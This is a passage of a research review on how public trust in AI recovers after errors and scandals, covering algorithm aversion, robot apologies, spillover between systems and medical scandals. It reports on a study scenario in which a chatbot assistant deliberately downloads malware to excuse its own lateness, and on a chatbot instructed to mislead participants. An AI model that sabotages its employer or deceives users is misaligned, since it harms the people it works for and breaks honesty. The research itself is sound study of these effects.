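People who trust a partner a lot before a breach might forgive more readily, or they might feel betrayed and react more strongly. The claim about AI holds only if the stronger reaction leaves them less trusting than people who were wary all along.

Several studies suggest that early trust can survive a later violation. *The (mostly) robust influence of initial trustworthiness beliefs* (Campagna, Mislin and colleagues, 2022) combined a field study with two experiments and found that people's first beliefs about someone's trustworthiness still shaped how they behaved in a later exchange, even when that person had violated their trust in between. In the experiments in *Honesty biases trustworthiness impressions*, signs of dishonesty lowered trust only in partners who had not already built a reputation for honesty. Participants kept trusting partners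 with a good reputation after those partners had stopped deserving it. Such lasting trust protects a company after a single failure, but it also leaves people exposed to a company that has become dishonest.

*The Influence of Prior Commitment to an Institution* (Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider, 1992) provides the best-known evidence for a betrayal effect. One study followed employees who had kept their jobs when their employer laid off others, and a second followed citizens' commitment to legal authorities. In both, the people most committed beforehand reacted worst when they thought the institution had acted unfairly. The studies have a considerable advantage over games with a stranger because they involved real institutions that mattered to people's lives. However, the researchers did not assign participants their level of commitment or their view of what was fair.

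Much of the conflict disappears once the size of a drop is separated from the level where it ends. Suppose one employee's commitment drops from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale and another's drops from 4 to 3. The first drop is twice as large, but that employee is still more committed. People who start low also have less room to fall. So a steeper decline among employees who started out more committed is compatible with the finding that early trust still helps after a breach.

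High trust may also make people less likely to see an event as a betrayal, but more upset if they do. Brockner and colleagues point to earlier research in which loyal people judged their dealings with an institution to be fairer than less loyal people did, possibly because they interpreted the same treatment more kindly. A scandal probably makes a kind interpretation harder to maintain, because it is widely publicized and has a clear culprit. If so, experiments in which participants must notice and interpret the breach on their own may exaggerate how much a good reputation would protect an AI company.

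The distinction between competence and integrity predicts well which repairs will work, but it doesn't reliably predict whether earlier trust will help or hurt. One possibility is that high trust cushions competence failures and worsens integrity failures. The study of unfair institutions fits this idea, since unfairness concerns principles more than skill, but other experiments do not. Lount and colleagues had their program defect twice in a row so that students would not take the breach for a slip, and ten good rounds beforehand still cushioned it. In the experiments on honest reputations, earlier trust cushioned even dishonesty. None of these experiments varied both earlier trust and the kind of failure. Kim and colleagues, for instance, gave every student the same unfamiliar accountant, so earlier trust did not vary.

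When Campagna and colleagues left two weeks between meetings, people's first beliefs about each other no longer had a simple effect. According to *No second chance to make trusting first impression, or is there?* (2021), a press release about the research, the people trusted most at a later meeting were those who had made a poor first impression and then passed up a chance to cheat. This gives some support to the idea that a technology can benefit from low early expectations, provided people see it clearly exceed them. But an AI system that simply becomes more accurate may not earn the same credit as a person who chose not to cheat.

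### From one partner to an industry

Most of the participants were American students with little to lose. Schweitzer and colleagues paid each person for one randomly chosen round, worth at most $18, and the students who judged the accountant had no money at stake. The sessions were also short. The one with the lying partner lasted an hour and a half. Lount and colleagues concede that ten rounds of cooperation can't match a week or a year of working with someone, and they suspect that real betrayals provoke stronger reactions than the ones in their experiments.

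Some of the results may also apply to companies. *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (ASU News, 2021) describes research that classified companies' responses to a crisis and then tracked media coverage for seven days. An apology could make matters worse, and the researcher interviewed gives the same explanation as Kim and colleagues, that it admits a lack of integrity. However, a week of media coverage is a poor measure of whether the public's trust recovers.

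The biggest difference between these experiments and an AI scandal is that each participant dealt with only one partner. Participants could refuse to cooperate, but they couldn't switch to a more honest partner, and they never had to decide whether one partner's lie was a reason to distrust the next.

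## Experiments on trust after an AI makes a mistake

People may lose more trust in a machine that makes a mistake than in a person who makes the same one. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. People who see a statistical model or computer program err often stop using it, even if it is more accurate than whatever they use instead. If the effect is strong and lasting, early overtrust in AI could make later trust harder to earn, because people who expect too much of a machine will eventually see it fail.

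### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of whether people still rely on a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In one, 361 people forecast how well real applicants had done in a business-school programme. Some first watched the model make 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate each one was. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a cash bonus. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts.

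Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen its practice forecasts. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they made their own errors. Part of the drop in confidence in the model may have corrected earlier overconfidence, since its practice forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average, probably more than people expected. But people's own forecasts were off by about 27 points, so betting on them over the model's was a mistake.

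This pattern resembles the claim about overtrust. People started with more confidence in the model than in themselves, lost that confidence when they saw its record, and then used it too little, even though it performed better than they did. However, they chose only once, a few minutes after the practice round, so the studies can't show whether they would have returned to the model later. The researchers also didn't lead some people to expect more of the model than other people did.

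Later research found conditions under which people tolerate a machine's errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that people trust an algorithm more after an error if they think it can learn from the error. This could help AI developers, who revise their products after failures, but also companies that only claim their systems are learning.

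### Chatbots that keep getting it wrong

People may be less averse to chatbots than to statistical models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser and then answered those five again. In the experiment that compared advisers, people accepted a chatbot's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. Some of that gap may be because the chatbot argued well, since conversations persuaded people far more often than a hint that only named an answer.

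In another experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. For some, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. Among students who disagreed with it, it persuaded 56% on the first question but only 35% on the fourth. For the fifth question, the researchers had picked one that each student felt very unsure about. The chatbot persuaded 61% on that question, whether or not it was right this time, while guessing alone would have produced about 40%. The students seem to have learned to resist the chatbot when they felt sure, while still following it when they felt unsure.

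When nobody told participants the right answers, they learned nothing about a chatbot's reliability. A chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38%. Errors that nobody points out do not lower trust, so overtrust can last until someone publicises the failures all at once. A scandal may then be the first clear feedback many users get, and at least part of the fall in trust that follows will correct earlier overtrust.

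People who see an AI's errors may still adjust their trust too little. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool that failed to draw one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the same error rate and didn't mind risk would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. By that standard, bids were much too low after one error and about right after five. Trust therefore changed too little with the tool's reliability, which Lee and See call poor resolution. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. Errors on easy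 diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

Studies that don't control who sees an error can exaggerate its effect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), AI advice sometimes contradicted a view that participants held strongly, and they barely changed it. On the next task, they changed their view in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, rounds and starting opinions, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent reaction to the AI's mistakes came from these differences, such as some people rarely following advice at all.

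### Early and late errors

An early error should do the most damage, because people have little experience to base their trust on, and a bad start did the most damage in the game that Lount and colleagues studied. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested this with an AI in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. They asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases, each time before and after seeing the AI's advice, which was wrong either early or late in the series. The trust people reported fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

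*When Algorithms Err*, which describes two experiments with a predictive algorithm, found more lasting damage. A substantial error reduced reliance persistently if people had just started using the algorithm, but less and only temporarily if they had used it for a long time. Timing no longer made a significant difference when users had more control over how to use the predictions. Such control could explain why reliance recovered in the experiment with the legal cases, where people formed their own judgement first and then decided how far to move towards the AI's advice. They also saw the advice on every case, however little they trusted it, which ruled out the hot stove effect.

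Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 364 people to imagine checking images for military threats or for social media posts harmful to children. An AI classified 14 images and, for most participants, wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the error was severe and came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when the error on the last image was mild. The loss of trust from late, severe errors was statistically significant in the military setting but not in the social media one.

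The disagreement probably comes from when the researchers measured trust. Freel and colleagues asked about it only once, after the last image. People who saw an error on the first image had seen 13 correct answers after it by then, while people who saw an error on the last image had seen none after it. In the recovery equation, the late group reported trust at its low point, *F*, and the early group reported trust partway back to *L*. The result shows that a recent error lowers trust more than an older one, but not that late errors do more lasting harm. The experiment did not measure reliance, so its results apply only to reported trust.

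Participants' comments suggest that recovery depends on the stakes. In the social media setting, one person who first thought the AI was bad found it "surprisingly really good" once it got everything else right. In the military setting, some people who saw a severe error at the start remained wary for the whole session. Their wariness can be reasonable, because thirteen correct answers in a row are good evidence that a system isn't wrong half the time but little evidence about whether it makes a disastrous error once in every hundred cases.

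Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) tracked the recovery of trust step by step in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, 68 people watched a chatbot answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. They rated each answer's reliability and their trust in the model. Trust dropped immediately and then recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings, so people could see that the answers were good again before they trusted the model. The reliability ratings were opinions about the answers and did not measure reliance. In their comments, participants expressed distrust that had outlasted the error.

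In Martell and colleagues' experiment, trust rose after the error along a logarithmic curve, which climbs ever more slowly but never levels off. This is evidence of a slow recovery, but it doesn't show where trust would eventually have settled, so it doesn't establish their warning that early errors may "irrevocably" damage trust. A full return to the earlier level would not necessarily have been right either. The model got 19 of 20 questions right, so anyone who had trusted it completely before the error had overtrusted it.

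An AI may lose more trust when it sounds sure of its wrong answers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions. When the AI was overconfident on only one type of question, people trusted it less on that type, as well-calibrated users should. This suggests that lasting distrust does not necessarily extend to everything a system does.

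Severity matters with robots as well. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Participants considered some failures mild (the robot froze for 15 seconds) and others severe (it put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick one up and carried on as if it had). Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure, and it stayed near that level after the next two. The experiment did not measure reliance, and it could not detect any recovery between failures because, after the first puzzle, people rated the robot only when it had just failed.

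Participants trusted the robot less after a failure if the previous failure had been mild rather than severe. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a severe failure shocks people more after a mild one. That is plausible, but the combined effect of the two failures' severity was not statistically significant. Only the six participants whose robot froze every time experienced two mild failures in a row, which is too few for a useful comparison.

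The experiments on timing somewhat support the idea that releasing an unreliable AI early makes people slower to rely on it later. They support the claim about overtrust less directly, because the researchers controlled when the AI failed but not how much people trusted it beforehand. A wary public that tried the same early product would see the same errors, so those errors could slow later reliance even without overtrust.

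### Apologies and explanations by machines

Among people, an apology helps more after an honest mistake than after deliberate cheating. This rule is harder to apply to an AI because users often can't tell the two apart. Jones and colleagues had instructed their chatbot to mislead people. Students whose chatbot was wrong in the first four conversations knew it was unreliable but had little idea why. They rated the idea that it had made errors 5.7 out of 7, and the idea that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers 5.9.

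*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sebo and others in which an apology helped repair trust after people put a robot's error down to a lack of competence. It also cites a study by Kox and others in which more transparent explanations of a robot's mistake led to higher and more stable trust.

Esterwood and Robert tested whether apologies, denials, promises and explanations could repair trust in a study of 240 people whose robot failed three times. According to Webb and colleagues, none of these brought trust back to its level before the failures or fully repaired belief in the robot's integrity. But because the robot kept failing, trust may not have had time to recover between failures. The results therefore apply better to a company that apologises and then has another scandal than to one that fixes the fault.

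Webb and colleagues gave people more time to regain trust. In their computer game, 38 people fought fires alongside a robot, which at one point did not come when called. It was helping someone leave the building, but players couldn't see this. Half the players received the message "I'm busy", and the other half learned that the robot had to help with an evacuation first. The robot came back after 30 seconds and worked normally from then on. Players rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 during the game.

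| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust but had a large effect on recovery. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, however, trust fell almost as much with an explanation (5.79 points out of roughly 70) as without one (6.35 points). The robot had also done nothing wrong, so the explanation corrected a misunderstanding, which a company explaining a real fault cannot do.

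Apologies alone seem to achieve less. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust when the robot was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. Every participant received the apology, so some of that trust might have returned without it. Most of the gain was in ratings of the robot's communication, and its perceived competence recovered only partly. This is roughly how sensible users should respond, since an apology is not evidence of competence.

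Whether a machine admits a failure may matter more than what it says about it. In the puzzle experiment, people trusted the robot more when it acknowledged that it had misplaced or failed to pick up a piece than when it carried on in silence. A vague statement that something might have gone wrong, with a request for help, worked about as well as a full explanation followed by a correction. Acknowledging the failure made no reliable difference when the robot had only frozen. Martell and colleagues also found no difference between showing the model's confidence in its answers, explaining what it could do and giving users more control. Every participant received one of the three, so all of them may have helped equally or not at all.

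Some of these findings give companies an incentive to be less than honest. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot left the route a person had told it to take. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting an integrity failure repaired it worst. But false excuses can come to light, and broken promises damage trust in machines too. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Nesset and others in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. Trust fell further than it did when the robot had made no promise.

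### An AI that corrects a human adviser

Most of these experiments put AI in the role of an adviser or helper. AI can also act as an overseer, and people might come to trust it in that role by watching it catch mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. They had 157 people play a student planning courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first missed that the student was not allowed to take one of the courses. The adviser then caught the mistake by consulting a rule book, by asking an AI to check the plan, or through an automatic warning from the AI. The student always ended up with a valid plan.

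The adviser's error lowered trust in the adviser on every measure and made people less willing to use the adviser again. People trusted the AI about as much when it had caught an error as when there had been no error to catch. Whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI stepped in automatically made no significant difference. Trust in the adviser fell least with automatic checks, but that difference was too small to be reliable.

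This suggests that AI overseers may not win trust by visibly doing their job. Catching a mistake shows that the overseer works, but it also reveals that someone made a mistake, and people seem to notice the mistake more. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a company that publicises what its AI monitors catch could reduce people's trust in its staff without increasing their trust in the monitors.

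However, the experiment is limited evidence about AI overseers that people already distrust. Participants had no earlier reason to distrust the AI. They also saw it make at most one correction, and a long run of successful checks might persuade people even though one did not. The AI was never wrong, so the results don't show how people react when an AI overseer raises a false alarm or misses a real danger. Only 109 participants rated the AI, so the experiment could have missed a small gain in trust.

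### What a session of minutes says about years

Nearly all of these experiments were short. The forecasting task in the laboratory studies by Dietvorst and colleagues took 20 minutes, the image study about 14 and the firefighting game about 20. The experiments are good evidence of how far trust falls right after an error, but much weaker evidence of how long it takes to recover, because people seem to regain trust by seeing successes, and participants can see many of those in a few minutes. The trivia chatbot gave 17 correct answers after its mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot one important question a week would have to keep asking for about four months to see as many.

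That last condition may matter most, because disappointed people outside the laboratory can stop using the AI. Short experiments therefore probably make trust look easier to recover than it is for people who can do without AI. But they may also exaggerate how much a single failure matters to people who keep using it, because one error in 14 cases may seem more serious than one error in several years of daily use.

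There is little evidence from longer use, but it is somewhat encouraging. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, combined laboratory experiments with fieldwork. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Kahr and others in which logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more over time. They learned to anticipate its suggestions and made small adjustments to them, which fits the finding that people tolerate errors better when they have some control. A University of Zurich summary, *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!*, adds that early experiences may anchor later behaviour.

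None of the errors in these experiments amounted to a scandal. Ethical rules required every failure in the robot puzzle study to be harmless, and participants in the other studies risked at most a small bonus. They saw no news coverage or victims, and no company had hidden anything from them. An AI's mistake in a laboratory is almost purely a failure of competence, and the experiments suggest that trust usually recovers at least partly from such failures if people keep seeing the system work. The experiments can't show what happens when the public learns that a company knew about a fault and sold the product anyway.

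## Whether one AI's failure counts against others

A scandal can harm trust in reliable AI systems only if people hold one system's failure against others. Most experiments on machine errors track trust in a single AI, so they can't show whether people who lose trust in it would also reject a better one. Psychologists have mostly studied this question by asking people to read about one system's failure and then judge another system they know almost nothing about.

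### From one state's algorithm to another's

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, all with plans registered in advance. One study used a real news story from Arkansas, where an algorithm recalculated how much home care disabled residents would get. Without explanation, it cut care for a woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32. Some of the 205 participants read this story, and others read a version in which a person made the cut. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

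Participants thought Kentucky's algorithm was more likely to fail than its human employee. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalise more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. The results were similar for other government decisions.

| Decision and participants | Algorithm | Person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care, online sample | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
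| Social security, representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, online sample | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

The effect size is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. An effect size of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories made no difference.

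People seem to generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's because they think algorithms are more alike. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people doing it at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap between the two failure ratings. Participants who did well on a 16-question test of AI knowledge showed the effect as much as the rest.

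In another study, some participants also read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly above the 4.45 for a person. None of the main studies included a group that read about no failure, so participants might have thought algorithms less reliable from the start. But then learning that algorithms differ should have had little effect. The drop of 0.64 points is probably the best estimate of how much blame spread, although participants may also have guessed from the message what answer the researchers wanted.

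Among 400 people who read about errors in British welfare payments, the gap between how much they generalised from an algorithm's failure and from a human's grew with their discomfort with new technology. The gap was not significant among the more comfortable participants. If anything, this suggests that a public that overtrusts AI would spread blame less than a wary one. However, discomfort with technology is not quite the same as low trust in AI, and the researchers measured participants' discomfort without changing it.

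### Human oversight and the use of public services

Human oversight appeared to remove the effect. In a study of 304 people, two groups read that an algorithm in Michigan had miscalculated most disability benefits. One group then rated the likelihood of error for an Ohio algorithm that would make the final decision, giving it 5.39. The other group gave 4.30 to an Ohio algorithm that would make a first calculation to help a person decide. A third group read about a human failure in Michigan and rated a person in Ohio at 4.60.

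This is weaker support for human overseers than it seems. The person in Ohio made the decisions rather than checking the algorithm's, so participants may have been judging a human official who had a useful tool. Nobody in the story had overseen the Michigan algorithm either. If a human reviewer had approved its bad decisions, people might have doubted reviewers in other states too.

Three further studies asked whether people would still use public services after reading about a failure by an algorithm or a person. Participants said how likely they would be to apply for help if their own state used the same kind of decision-maker, and they were less willing when it was an algorithm. On a scale where 7 meant least willing, the algorithm and human averages were 3.15 and 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 and 2.93 for family assistance, and 4.36 and 3.56 for consumer protection. The expectation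 that the second algorithm would make mistakes accounted for only 24% to 30% of each gap. The rest may reflect a dislike of having algorithms decide such things, which people could have had before they read about any failure.

Distrust of an algorithm may also extend to the institution using it. After reading about a failure to monitor child abuse properly in one county, participants rated their trust in the Rhode Island police at 2.52 out of 7 if the police used an algorithm for this work and 4.02 if they employed a person. Again, no group rated the police without first reading about a failure.

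Blame may spread less between companies than between algorithms. Longoni and colleagues had 299 people read about a scandal over miscalculated benefits that involved an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the likelihood that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, another person at 4.46 and another brand at 4.21. They mostly attributed the brand's scandal to human decisions. A scandal that people blame on an AI company's managers might therefore harm its rivals less than one they blame on the AI itself. The study didn't involve AI companies, so Waymo's experience after its rival Cruise's scandal is a more realistic test.

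### An assistant that sabotages its employer

The government algorithms made errors, but an AI scandal may also involve what looks like deliberate wrongdoing. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examines moral spillover, the spread of moral judgments from one individual to a group. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software for its work. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally, for example by breaking the law against orders.

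In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people rated all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group judged | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, spillover was not significantly greater for chatbots than for human assistants. In the second, it occurred only for AI. These experiments included participants who read about no wrongdoing, so they are better evidence that blame spreads than the comparisons between algorithms and officials. But people did not blame all AIs equally. The sabotage raised the rating of the AI called Ezal by 2.79 points and the rating of AIs in general by 1.10, about 40% as much.

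The "double standard" in the title needs qualifying, because even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Opinions of AIs fell further than opinions of humans because they had started higher.

It is also unsurprising that one bad employee didn't change anyone's opinion of all humanity. People know far more humans than AIs, so one more example should affect their view of AI more. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral expectations of AIs and struggle to tell different kinds apart. If so, spillover should shrink as people get to know several systems well. The experiments can't isolate the cause, because the second one simultaneously changed the assistant's name, the group's size and the number of groups each person rated.

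*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors, in four experiments, but explains this differently. The researchers attribute it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. This fits Reich, Kaju and Maglio's finding that people trust an algorithm more after an error if they think it can learn.

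People may also generalise from one algorithm to others when they use algorithms themselves. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied people working with several algorithms on tasks such as forecasting. According to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

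### Mistakes that no competent person would make

A single AI may do hundreds of jobs, so a failure at one could reduce trust in the others. When people used one AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, Biswas and colleagues found that those whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. If a failure has the same effect, losing 30 points of confidence in an AI's grammar would initially lower confidence in its travel advice by about 9 to 12 points. Some of this link may arise because some people are more optimistic about AI in general. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

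Some failures lower people's opinion of an AI much more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. This makes sense when judging a human. Suppose a strong maths student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 20%. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, failing a hard problem lowers the chance that they are strong from 50% to 33%. Failing an easy one lowers it to about 6%. The same reasoning goes wrong for an AI if problems that are easy for humans are not especially easy for it.

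Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 school maths problems to study what people expect of AI. An early version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard humans found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that humans found hard. They also lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

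Their field experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 current or expectant parents saw answers that were useless because the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Some were misunderstandings a human might have, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food in reply to the same question. (These examples illustrate the design and weren't the answers parents saw.) Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but trust fell 75% more after the strange ones. Afterwards, 39% of parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen more humanlike ones. Dewey is accurate most of the time, so many parents may have turned down useful advice.

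This habit can also produce overtrust, because people are too impressed when an AI succeeds at something humans find hard. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and only 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants gave the AI every problem when it had a name and a humanlike style, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box.

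In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people who reason this way adopt AI later than they should as it improves, and then use it even for jobs that humans do better. Undertrust comes first, the reverse of the order in the claim about early overtrust, although a single bad reaction to a mistake on an easy task could still follow a period of excessive trust.

Evidence from people's bids for an AI tool is less clear. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids were about as high after errors on easy diagrams as after errors on hard ones. But errors on easy diagrams did slightly more damage to participants' opinions of how useful AI in general would be to them. The effect on bids may have been small because participants saw ten results with a clear pattern, which made the tool's weaknesses easy to learn. News coverage of a scandal, by contrast, may show only the most ridiculous mistake.

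### Judgments made minutes after a story

None of these studies measured spillover to a different system after a delay. Longoni and colleagues asked for ratings immediately after the news story, and Manoli and colleagues suggest that later research should follow up with participants after weeks or months. Dreyfuss and Raux tracked real use after their experiment, but only of Dewey, the same chatbot that had made the mistakes. Of the parents who had seen strange mistakes, 1.3% (about six people) used it, compared with 3.3% (about 15) of the others.

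The studies also cover another system in use at the same time, whereas the claim is about better systems that arrive later. People might see a new generation of AI as a different kind of thing, which would protect it as the message about contractors did. But that message came from researchers with nothing to sell. After a scandal, people may not believe a company that says its new model is nothing like the old one, because the company has an obvious reason to say so.

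Participants also knew almost nothing about the second system, so the failed one was their main evidence. Someone who has used a chatbot successfully for a year has better evidence about it than a story about a rival's failure. The ratings therefore probably tell us more about how people treat unfamiliar systems than about whether they abandon ones they know.

### When it is reasonable to generalise

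Longoni and colleagues describe people as overgeneralising, but their studies can't show that the ratings were too pessimistic. That would require knowing how often the second state's algorithm was actually wrong. People also have a good reason to generalise more from software than from other people. A contractor can sell the same program to many states, whereas an official in Arkansas makes decisions only there. Companies also build many AI products on the same underlying model, and any of them may inherit its faults.

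How far distrust should spread depends on how likely the systems are to share the fault. Let *s* be the chance that a second system has the same fault as the first, and *p* the chance that it would be faulty for other reasons. Once the first has failed, the chance that the second is faulty is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

If *p* is 10% and the systems have almost nothing in common, with *s* at 5%, the chance rises only to 14.5%. If they probably use the same model, with *s* at 60%, it rises to 64%. Longoni and colleagues think that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies use different contractors or build their own. But the agencies may all test what they buy poorly, which would make *s* larger than a comparison of the algorithms suggests.

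AI models from different developers also share weaknesses. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models in which failing models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the best models agreed most. This measures how similar their mistakes are, not how often one fails when another does. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes related research on people whom every commercial model in a market misclassifies. These people would be right to expect the next model to misclassify them too.

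How much one AI's failure counts against others also depends on the type of failure. A programming error in one state's benefits formula is little evidence about a chatbot, but a weakness in a common training method is evidence about every model trained that way. If a company hid a fault because honesty was unprofitable, its competitors may be tempted to do the same. Newcomers can also inherit a bad reputation and then behave as badly as people expect, as in Tirole's model.

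*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that AI agents also vary in how much they generalise from one teammate's failure. Some models checked only that teammate's work more closely, while others became more cautious about the whole team. Which response works better depends on the setting.

When products share a fault, repairing it should restore trust in every product that receives the repair. Saying that AI systems have little in common would be accurate for benefit calculators that different contractors built separately, but it would be false reassurance for ten products that run on the same model.

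## Medical scandals and later vaccine and health-care refusal

Economists have followed the effects of several medical scandals for years or decades, using vaccination cards, household surveys and death statistics. Most of these data measure people's behavior rather than their stated trust in doctors, although some of that behavior, such as how often they saw a doctor, was self-reported. The scandals were real events in which people were seriously harmed or deceived, and the public learned who was responsible.

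To estimate a scandal's effect, researchers compare groups that it affected to different degrees. Suppose vaccination falls from 60% to 50% in a region strongly affected by news of a scandal, and from 60% to 58% in a region barely affected. The second region suggests that vaccination would have dropped by two points anyway, so the scandal probably caused the other eight. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It works only if vaccination would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the scandal. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether vaccination rates in the two regions followed similar trends beforehand. The method also misses any harm that the scandal did equally everywhere.

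These studies compare people by how exposed they were to a scandal, not by how much they had trusted beforehand, so they can show that a scandal does lasting harm but not that earlier overtrust made the harm worse.

### A fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound. The Guardian revealed the ruse that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban had long described vaccines as a plot to sterilise Muslims. They now also accused vaccinators of being spies, and could cite the CIA's campaign as evidence.

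*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) studied 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Most children who received a first polio dose did so within three months of birth, so parents of children born before March 2011 had usually decided whether to vaccinate before the news broke, while parents of children born after July 2011 decided afterwards. The researchers compared the change in vaccination between these two groups in districts where Islamist parties had more support at the 2008 election with the change in districts where they had less. They expected the Taliban's messages to reach and persuade more parents where support was high. They counted a dose only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card.

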